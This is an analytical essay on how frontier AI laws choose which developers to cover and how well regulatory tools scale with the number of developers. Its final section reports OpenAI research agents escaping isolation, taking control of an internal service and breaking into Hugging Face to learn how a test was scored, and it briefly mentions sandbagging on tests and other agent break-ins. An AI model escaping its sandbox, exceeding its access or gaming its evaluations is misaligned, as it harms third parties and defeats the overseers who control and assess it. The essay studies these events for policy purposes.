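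Ball and Ramakrishnan are less worried that the leading developers will escape regulation, because they expect those developers to keep using more compute and the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed whatever threshold legislators set today. But the same growth also pushes less capable models over the threshold, and these take up the time of inspectors who should be studying the most dangerous ones. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models across the industry and still miss an efficient newcomer.

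A law could avoid the proxy by naming dangerous abilities directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage developers from looking for those abilities, as badly designed liability does. Leicht adds in *A Moving Target*, a mid-2025 commentary, that such a condition is likely to be either too vague to apply or so specific that a developer could game it, for instance by having its model underperform on the test. The AI Act limits this problem by combining the two approaches. Its presumption covers large models before anyone has tested them, and the Commission can designate small ones that turn out to be unusually capable.

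### What counts as training

Someone also has to add up the operations. The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Their wording clearly includes the kind of training that made o1 successful. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several harder cases:

- One model writes practice problems for another. Do the operations that produced this synthetic data count?
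- A training run breaks down and restarts from a saved copy. Does the developer count the repeated work twice, and does it count an experiment that added nothing?
- A model goes on learning from its users after release. If everything it does is training, almost any popular model will eventually cross the line.
- A covered model discovers a more efficient design, which the developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. Does the second model inherit the status of the one that designed it?

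Legislators can answer these questions, but their answers may differ. A recital of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total and refers to work done before deployment. The state definitions mention neither. A model near a threshold could be above it under one method of counting and below it under another. These differences hardly matter for a developer at five times the threshold and matter most to a company that wants to stay just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that regulators would respond to such companies by auditing training records at great expense without making anyone safer.

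Even a perfect count would describe only one model at a time. Developers now split large tasks among many copies of small models working in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that dozens of these are less dangerous together than one large model. A foreign government might also steal a developer's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems, and neither of these risks comes from a model.

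### Covering the company

Because of such risks, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose an entity-based trigger, which determines whether a law applies by looking at a feature of the company instead of the model. As an example, they describe a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They suggest that legislators could count spending on compute instead.

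Advocates of entity-based regulation cite finance as their main precedent. The United States regulates many banks and insurers as institutions but approves medicines one product at a time. A medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's controls can quickly make a safe product risky. A widely used AI system is closer to the bank's product because its developer keeps changing it and new attacks on it keep appearing. An entity-based law would also cover the developer's activities as a whole, so regulators would not have to decide whether an update was a "new model".

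Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the trigger to go out of date slowly, because the list of leading companies changes less often than their methods. The release of o1-mini, for example, would not have affected OpenAI's status. But more companies will cross a spending threshold as the industry's budgets grow, and a cheaper training method could let a newcomer reach the frontier while spending less. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's own estimate of what frontier systems cost, the $1 billion threshold could already miss a developer whose costs are at the lower end.

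Research spending may also be hard to verify. Private companies do not normally publish detailed research budgets, so a regulator would need access to their accounts. The draft definition counts work that aims, expressly or foreseeably, at abilities comparable to typical human cognition, and a large technology company could dispute for years which of its engineers do such work.

A developer could try to evade the trigger by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has dealt with this tactic before. Courts can look through a company to its owners, labour law can treat related businesses as a single employer, and banking regulators check whether companies are under common control. They add that evasion would be conspicuous because there are so few frontier developers. Their reply is persuasive for subsidiaries but less so for partnerships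 between independent companies, where one might pay for the computing while the other does the research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a more serious weakness, for which they admit they have no very good answer. If dangerous abilities spread widely, companies well behind the frontier could sell or publish models that help people make biological weapons, and a trigger aimed at the biggest spenders would miss them. A second entity-based regime might work while there were few such companies. If there were many, governments could restrict who may possess powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing in the defence of critical infrastructure, and they maintain that the most advanced developers would still need rules of their own.

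The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If legislators wait until then to act, the full delay between a capability and a rule governing it will begin again.

### One definition in three states

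California, New York and Illinois single out developers by compute and revenue, in almost identical words. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have more duties, and in California only they face civil penalties under SB 53, so a smaller frontier developer has some obligations but can't be fined under that law for ignoring them.

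The revenue test protects startups, but developers often build capable models before they earn much revenue. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product on sale would count as small. Even if its first product were an immediate success, it would not become "large" until the next calendar year. A profitable carmaker would be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training its first model of that size.

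According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models made by distillation, which means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" had to have spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act of March 2026 dropped the cost and distillation tests and adopted California's revenue line. The distillation clause would have been difficult to enforce, because a developer could deny copying a rival's model, but it did address small models with large abilities, which the remaining compute test does not.

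Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

Small differences in wording could matter to companies near the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose one subsidiary of a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model is over the threshold, but neither subsidiary has used that much compute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which would let the regulator treat the two as one developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version from before the governor signed it, has the same definition.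 California's SB 53 pools affiliates' revenue but has no equivalent definition for their compute, so the state would have to rely on a court to treat the subsidiaries as one developer.

Companies that modify someone else's model face a similar uncertainty, and Cooley advises them to check whether the New York law covers them. The California and New York laws usually don't, because they require that the person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The engrossed Illinois bill leaves out those words and refers to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the specification. This probably means the same thing, but it is more open to legal dispute.

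New York also exempts accredited colleges in the state that do academic research, which California does not. New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's law has no express limit, although the state's courts generally presume that its laws do not apply outside the state. Crowell & Moring read all three laws as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include every major developer in the world.

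### Four invented developers

Four hypothetical cases illustrate the effects of the different triggers. Atlas is a very large company that has trained the largest model so far. Wren is a small laboratory whose efficient reasoning model is almost as capable as Atlas's. Banyan is a foreign company that publishes the weights of a large model. Quill downloads Banyan's model and fine-tunes it to read invoices.

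| | Atlas | Wren | Banyan | Quill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^27 | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^24, on top of Banyan's |
| AI research spending a year | $6 billion | $300 million | $700 million | $20 million |
| Revenue last year | $30 billion | $50 million | $3 billion | $900 million |
| **Above 10^25 (EU)** | Covered | Missed, unless the Commission designates the model | Covered | Normally not covered |
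| **Above 10^26, no other test** | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered if Banyan's compute counts |
| **Within a factor of ten of the largest** | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered if Banyan's compute counts |
| **Over $1 billion in research** | Covered | Missed | Missed | Not covered |
| **10^26 and $500 million in revenue (states)** | Covered | Missed | Covered on paper | Not covered |

Every trigger covers Atlas. Banyan meets the compute thresholds but not the $1 billion threshold for research spending, even though nobody can withdraw its model after publication. Legislators could lower the spending threshold to $500 million, but doing so would also cover more companies far from the frontier. The state laws apply to published weights because they define deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model. Collecting a fine from a company with no American office would be difficult,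 though.

A law based only on the total compute behind a model would cover too much. It would treat Quill as a frontier developer, along with every other business that adapts Banyan's model, however harmless the purpose. The state laws avoid this by counting only the compute the company itself used. The Commission's guidelines similarly treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification took more than about a third of the original compute. But these exemptions depend on the amount of extra training, not its content, so a company that used the same 10^24 operations to teach the model virology and remove its refusals would also be exempt.

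Two years later, Atlas might train a model with 10^28 operations. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would then rise to 10^27, and Banyan's old model would fall below it even though its abilities had not changed. The fixed thresholds would still cover that model, along with many newer ones that nobody considers close to the frontier.

Wren is the most troubling case, because its model is nearly as powerful as Atlas's and none of the numerical tests covers it. New York's original distillation clause might have applied if Wren had trained its model on Atlas's output, but Wren would also have needed to spend over $100 million on compute to count as a large developer. The remaining option is for the Commission to designate the model based on its capabilities. The Commission would first have to notice Wren, perhaps through published test scores or a warning from its scientific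 panel, because the compute figure would not alert it.

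## Which tools depend on there being few developers

A law aimed at frontier developers can require anything from a published safety plan to the shutdown of a model. All of these tools get harder to use as more companies become able to train frontier models, but some are affected more than others. Reports and tests mainly get more expensive, because the regulator has more of them to read or run, and reports from six of seven developers are still useful. A shutdown order or a pause can fail completely if one capable developer ignores it. For example, a pause by six of the seven may only put the seventh in the lead.

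This section compares the tools in markets of seven, thirty and three thousand developers. There are roughly seven frontier developers today. Thirty is conceivable if training gets cheaper and more governments pay for a national champion. Three thousand would probably require leading developers to publish their weights, so that any business with rented chips could run and change a model as capable as theirs.

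### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. These duties add to the incident reports and quarterly summaries that developers send to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days.

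Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also demand information, and its AI Office sent the first binding requests on 29 August 2026, 27 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq. Some covered developers' security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 AI companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined as much as for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models.

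Disclosure requires relatively little knowledge from a regulator, which has to know who the developers are and understand the technology well enough to notice an evasive answer. The requests about training data show that one office can question thirty companies at once, though reading the answers takes longer than sending the questions. With three thousand developers, reports would have to follow a standard format that software could sort, and officials would read only a sample. Disclosure would become less effective gradually, since each report is useful on its own, but the developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to file one.

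The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties in this area and impose federal ones instead. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this ban. Under the bill text on Trahan's website, a developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Unlike SB 53, the bill would count a theft of weights or a loss of control as an incident even if no one was injured or killed. The online essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' escape in July 2026 even if they had never reached Hugging Face.

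### Testing before release

A developer's report can describe only what the developer looked for. In a test before release, outsiders examine the model themselves.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), created a voluntary system for giving the government early access to frontier models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government choose together which partners get it early. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

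The order gives the government no power to hold back a model that does badly, and it states that it must not be read as creating a compulsory licence or preclearance. Because the threshold depends on cyber abilities alone, a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet it.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging Trump to publish it. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do well on them and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because the public cannot tell which companies take part or whether a bad result ever changed a release.

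The EU's power to test is binding. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, then order corrections or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The office will probably test models mostly after release, because it normally asks for information first and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

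Testers need far more knowledge than readers of reports. They have to decide which abilities are dangerous, get the model to show them and judge whether a weak result reflects the model or the test. Suppose each developer releases three frontier models a year, and a proper test occupies ten specialists for a month. Each developer then requires

3 × 10 / 12 = 2.5

full-time testers. Seven developers need about 18, thirty need 75 and three thousand need 7,500. The Commission's AI safety unit, with its 40 or so staff, could probably cope with seven developers if testing were its main job, but not with thirty.

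A regulator could keep the work manageable by testing only the most capable models. It would no longer check every developer, but it would still learn which abilities other developers' models are likely to have after the follower lag. Hospitals and banks could use the lag to prepare.

### Audits and evaluators inside the company

Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety plan, or whether the plan is good enough. The difference matters because companies write their own plans, and a vague plan is easy to follow.

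Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which Zweifel-Keegan describes as its main difference from the Californian and New York laws. The FRONTIER Act would require a "large" developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, to have an annual audit of whether it had complied with its plan. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its plan and precautions were adequate. Both definitions also include a revenue test. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that a large developer's auditor would need only basic competence, not a full licence.

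The bill addresses some of the weaknesses of private verification. The verifier would report at least every six months and send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. Commerce would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report bad news, an incentive that credit rating agencies mostly lacked before 2008.

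The bill's standard for adequate precautions is less reassuring, because precautions meet it if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer that expects its model to cure cancer could therefore justify a considerable risk, and the people exposed to that risk might not be the ones who benefit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers similar ground without legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, signed the single page with Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers:

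- controls on models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They will "aim" for the board committee to meet by 31 January too.

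An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months, with nearly the same access as an employee, and can see problems that nobody thought to put in a report. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, notes that Anthropic has already begun giving METR researchers employee-like access. Lorica is generally wary of new regulation but likes this idea.

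How much access evaluators get can matter more than how long they spend. Mehta's proposal for bank-style supervision includes a measure of testing effort that reflects this. It adds up the hours *h* that each evaluator *i* spends on a model, weighted by independence *ι* and access *α*:

CRTH = Σ *h*ᵢ · *ι*ᵢ · *α*ᵢ,

where CRTH stands for cumulative red-team hours. Mehta suggests an *α* of 1 for full access to a model's weights and internals, 0.7 for the ability to fine-tune it and 0.2 for sending it questions through the ordinary interface. Ten fully independent testers who each spend 100 hours on the ordinary interface contribute 10 × 100 × 1 × 0.2 = 200 weighted hours. With full access they would contribute 1,000. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, and points out that a heavily tested model isn't necessarily safer, though an untested one is more uncertain.

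Audits may work better with thirty developers than with seven. An auditor with more potential clients depends less on any one of them and can compare what different companies do. With three thousand developers, many of the smaller ones could not afford full audits. Lorica prefers Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards, to the rating agencies as a model. Standard tests of this kind would suit a market with many developers better than placing evaluators in every company.

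### Licences and safety cases

An audited company can keep operating until someone finds a fault, while a company that needs a licence has to wait for the regulator's approval. No EU or American law currently requires a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model.

The registration rule in the FRONTIER Act partly resembles a licence. Starting a year after the bill became law, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement of its owners, offices and contacts. But the Commerce Department would not examine the model, and the fine for ignoring the rule would be only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company with a billion-dollar budget could easily pay. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, is closer to real licensing because it would forbid developers to deploy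 an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill's definition of deployment includes open-source release.

A regulator could decide whether to grant a licence by judging a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, which it couldn't do with a checklist written for all installations.

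The developer of a frontier model might begin by claiming that releasing the model will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. It could support the claim by showing that the model lacks the ability, for instance because novices using it did no better in a laboratory trial than novices with a search engine. If the model does have the ability, the developer could argue that its safeguards are sufficient, but it would need evidence that filters catch dangerous requests, that determined testers failed to get past them and that staff close abusive accounts quickly. The regulator looks for the weakest step, such as a filter that stops 99% of attempts when an attacker can try a thousand times.

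Developers who publish their weights can't rely on safeguards in this way, because users can remove them. They would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after further training. A safety-case requirement would be much stricter for open-weight models, even if it didn't mention them.

The main weakness is that nobody has an established way to prove such claims. Developers could write long documents that conceal how little they know, and a regulator would need experts as good as theirs to notice. With seven developers, a government could probably afford a team for each. It might manage thirty, since governments already license dozens of nuclear reactors one by one. Three thousand individual cases would be too many to review properly. A regulator could approve standard designs instead, as with cars, but anyone who modified a downloaded model would have a new design.

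Licensing can also keep the number of developers low. Established companies can afford a safety case more easily than newcomers, so they may welcome the requirement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). That concern is stronger for licences than for disclosure, which costs a small company much less.

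### Stop orders

Two bills in the US Congress would let the government order a developer to stop. The FRONTIER Act's power is meant to prevent a disaster, while the AI Kill Switch Act's is for responding to an incident. The table draws on the Trahan office's summary and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
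| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| When | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | After an incident, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in losses, a loss of control or interference with a shutdown |
| What it can stop | Development, release and internal use | Running the model, or access for some or all users |
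| How long | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | No fixed limit |
| How to contest it | Fast hearing at which the government must justify the order, then the courts | Petition within 48 hours, then an appeals court |
| Largest fine for defying it | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan. AP reported on 4 December that some lawmakers still wanted companies to keep a kill switch.

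The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to build in advance the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend a suspicious account. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The bill's starting definition includes only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside it. This is practical, since such a developer can't shut down other people's copies, but it exempts the models that are hardest to recall.

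If a petition against a Kill Switch order gets no answer within five days, it fails automatically and the order stands. The FRONTIER Act would give developers more protection, which may make officials slower to act. It would also make its own procedure the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress wanted both acts, it would have to reconcile that clause with the Kill Switch Act.

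A regulator needs more knowledge to issue a stop order than to use any of the tools discussed so far, and needs it quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. If a model escaped from its test environment without threatening dozens of lives, the escape would be reported, but Commerce might have no grounds to suspend the model. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* questions whether the bill provides enough of an institution to do the work. It also notes that Commerce could raise the bill's coverage thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training produced a dangerous model below those thresholds, officials could not extend the stop power to it.

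Having few developers makes stop orders practical but also disruptive. If only one company has a dangerous ability, one order can remove it from the market. The same order can also disable thousands of products built on that company's model. CISA would therefore have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and could plan for customers to switch to a backup or an earlier version. With thirty developers, both customers and attackers would find replacements more easily. With thousands, an order against one company would hardly affect access to the ability.

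### Coordinated slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for developing AI capabilities more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN. Trump dismissed the idea two days later. The chief executives' agreement did not commit any of them to a particular speed.

A developer may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, because slowing alone would lose it customers and staff to its rivals and barely delay the technology. An agreement solves this only if each party believes the others will keep to it.

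A developer that stays out limits how long the others can hold back. Suppose they are *F* months ahead of it, and agree to work at a fraction *s* of their normal pace while it continues at full speed. It catches up after

*F* / (1 − *s*)

months. With a lead of six months, a complete pause (*s* = 0) lasts six months before the leaders lose their advantage. At half speed they have 12 months, and at 80% of normal speed 30 months. The formula probably makes the abstainer look a little too fast, because followers learn from what the leaders release and would have less to copy. Still, it shows why a moderate slowdown can survive an outsider that would soon make a pause pointless.

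The difficulty of an agreement grows much faster than the number of parties. If *n* developers all check each other, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each independently keeps its word with probability *p*, the chance that all do is *pⁿ*.

| Capable developers | Pairs that have to check each other | Chance that all comply if *p* = 95% | Chance if *p* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 70% | 93% |
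| 30 | 435 | 21% | 74% |
| 3,000 | About 4.5 million | Practically zero | Practically zero |

In practice, one company's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat too, so their decisions are not independent. A common inspector would reduce the 21 pairs to seven inspections, but would not make the companies more honest.

Inspectors would also need something to measure. They could count chips and look for big training runs, since large data centres are hard to hide. It is harder to tell training from serving customers, and a method like the one behind o1 can improve a model without a larger training run. Some proposals instead restrict what developers do with their models. One would let companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier for internal AI research. A commenter on a post about it by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that it is hard to say when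 training ends, and that capabilities would build up without feedback from real use. Lorica has similar doubts about a ban on self-improving AI systems, because it is unclear whether using a coding assistant to speed up training would count.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. It would likely reject the same argument for a pact between AI companies to delay better models. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may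 raise further concerns.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for certain government-sponsored agreements. The Justice Department can also state in a letter that it doesn't intend to sue over a planned agreement, but this would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Any exemption would have to be narrow, since companies allowed to discuss the speed of research could easily go on to discuss prices. A government could avoid the problem by ordering each company to slow down, because the companies would then not need an agreement.

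The US government may not be able to issue such an order now. The AI Futures Project claimed that the government could require American companies to pace development with almost no further preparation. A reader replied that no statute mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability, so the president would have to rely on emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court recently interpreted narrowly in a case about tariffs, or on the Defense Production Act, which Congress designed to increase production. Another reader answered that Congress can pass a law within days in an acute emergency. Both replies are plausible, and together they suggest that a mandatory slowdown would come only after a disaster, unless Congress granted the powers earlier.

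Chinese developers would also have to take part. Otherwise, the leading developers could slow down only for as long as their lead lasted. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites only in 1988, after decades of negotiation about weapons whose effects everyone understood. Frontier AI has fewer sites to inspect than a large nuclear arsenal, but governments agree much less about the danger.

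### Promises and legal duties

Voluntary schemes start much sooner than laws. The Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Companies can also agree to things that a legislature would struggle to define, such as letting outsiders work in their offices.

A company can also withdraw its consent, and is most likely to do so when an evaluator's findings would delay a profitable model. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post point out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter. Baker Botts notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. The Accord also applies only to its signatories, which include no Chinese developers.

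A public promise still has some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and it is investigating several AI developers for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. A company that announces an independent audit and then fails to arrange one could face a claim. But the company would be liable for the misleading statement, not for the unsafe model, and it could protect itself by promising less.

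### Should transparency come first?

The American Enterprise Institute argues that regulation should start with mandated transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to publish a plan and follow it lets developers change their methods but stops them from quietly dropping a commitment. Transparency also costs new companies relatively little and gives legislators evidence for deciding whether they need stronger measures.

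Critics may still find this approach too weak, because a developer that must follow its own plan has an incentive to write an undemanding one. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by directing the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a published risk assessment is right. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

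The penalties in the state laws are small as well. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in every 18 minutes or less. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $900 million for the same company. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

The case for transparency is a convincing reason to require reports now, but a much weaker reason to delay the other tools. California needs more than two years just to open its register of auditors. The FRONTIER Act would give very large developers until a year after Commerce licensed the first suitable verifier to hire one. If legislators start work on audits and stop orders only after the reports reveal a serious danger, those tools will probably arrive after the danger has spread. Legislators could instead require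 reports immediately and set up the stricter tools at the same time, with powers that officials use only if the evidence calls for them.

### Three market structures

Whether a tool works depends on more than the number of developers. Regulating seven leading developers is less effective if other companies publish models that are nearly as good. The table is also based on the assumption that governments have authority over the leaders, but no single government currently has authority over all of them.

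| Tool | Few closed developers | Few leaders with open-weight followers | Wide diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Works, because a small office can read every report | Works for leaders and known publishers, but misses people who modify downloaded models | Partly works, because software can sort the reports but the worst actors won't file them |
| Testing before release | Works, with about 18 testers in the example above | Works as a warning of what followers will soon have, and as the last check before a developer publishes weights | Partly works, for the most capable models and a sample of the rest |
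| Audits and embedded evaluators | Works, though auditors depend on very few clients | Works for leaders, but not for companies that adapt published models | Partly works, through standard tests and spot checks in place of embedded staff |
| Licences and safety cases | Works if the regulator has experts who can judge the argument | Partly works, because foreign publishers can ignore the licence and nobody can withdraw their models | Fails, unless governments control who may possess a model |
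| Stop orders | Works, at a high cost to dependent businesses | Partly works, because an order stops a hosted model but not published copies | Fails, because users can switch to another model or run their own |
| Coordinated slowdown | Possible with verification, antitrust relief and every major country | Works only until the followers catch up | Fails, because nobody can verify thousands of parties and one is enough to break it |

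## What happens inside the company before release

Most of these tools are easiest to use on models already on sale, but developers use their models internally before release. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, 2025). If time horizons double every four months, a developer with the same head start today would have an internal model with a time horizon 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times that of its best public model. A regulator that supervises the right company but first examines models at release could therefore miss that company's most capable model.

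Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may use the model for legal or personnel work, but safety researchers worry most about its use in AI research, where it can help design, train or test its successor. OpenAI planned to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and that month it said it had succeeded by its own measurements. A model that does this kind of work can speed up progress across the whole frontier even if it is never released.

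### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models it did not intend to release. One of them later drove the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company ran many copies of the model as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. It meant to keep most of them isolated from one another and from the internet. On 12 May one agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then.

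A month later, agents gained administrator-level control of a software service inside OpenAI. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and decided they did not need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. The service failed on 4 July under the load from the agents, so OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

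Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these problems looked for ways to cheat, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI started the investigation that found the cause. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

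METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work. Almost all the records they studied dated from 7 July or later, so almost everything the public knows about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI.

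The company locked away the model's weights, delayed its reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and isolated its tests more strictly. It said its customers' data was not affected. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, so the problem was not limited to one developer.

### How long outsiders waited

The delay was longer in a case involving a Medicare portal. An AI agent gained access on 18 June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until 10 September. The table compares that interval with several from the Hugging Face incident.

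| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the Medicare portal, 18 June | Notice to the government, 10 September | 84 |
| First unauthorised internet access, 26 May | OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July | 56 |
| Security alert at OpenAI, 27 June | Notice to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 |
| Start of the break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | Notice to Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 |
| Alert that led OpenAI to the cause, 19 July | Notice to Hugging Face, 20 July | 1 |

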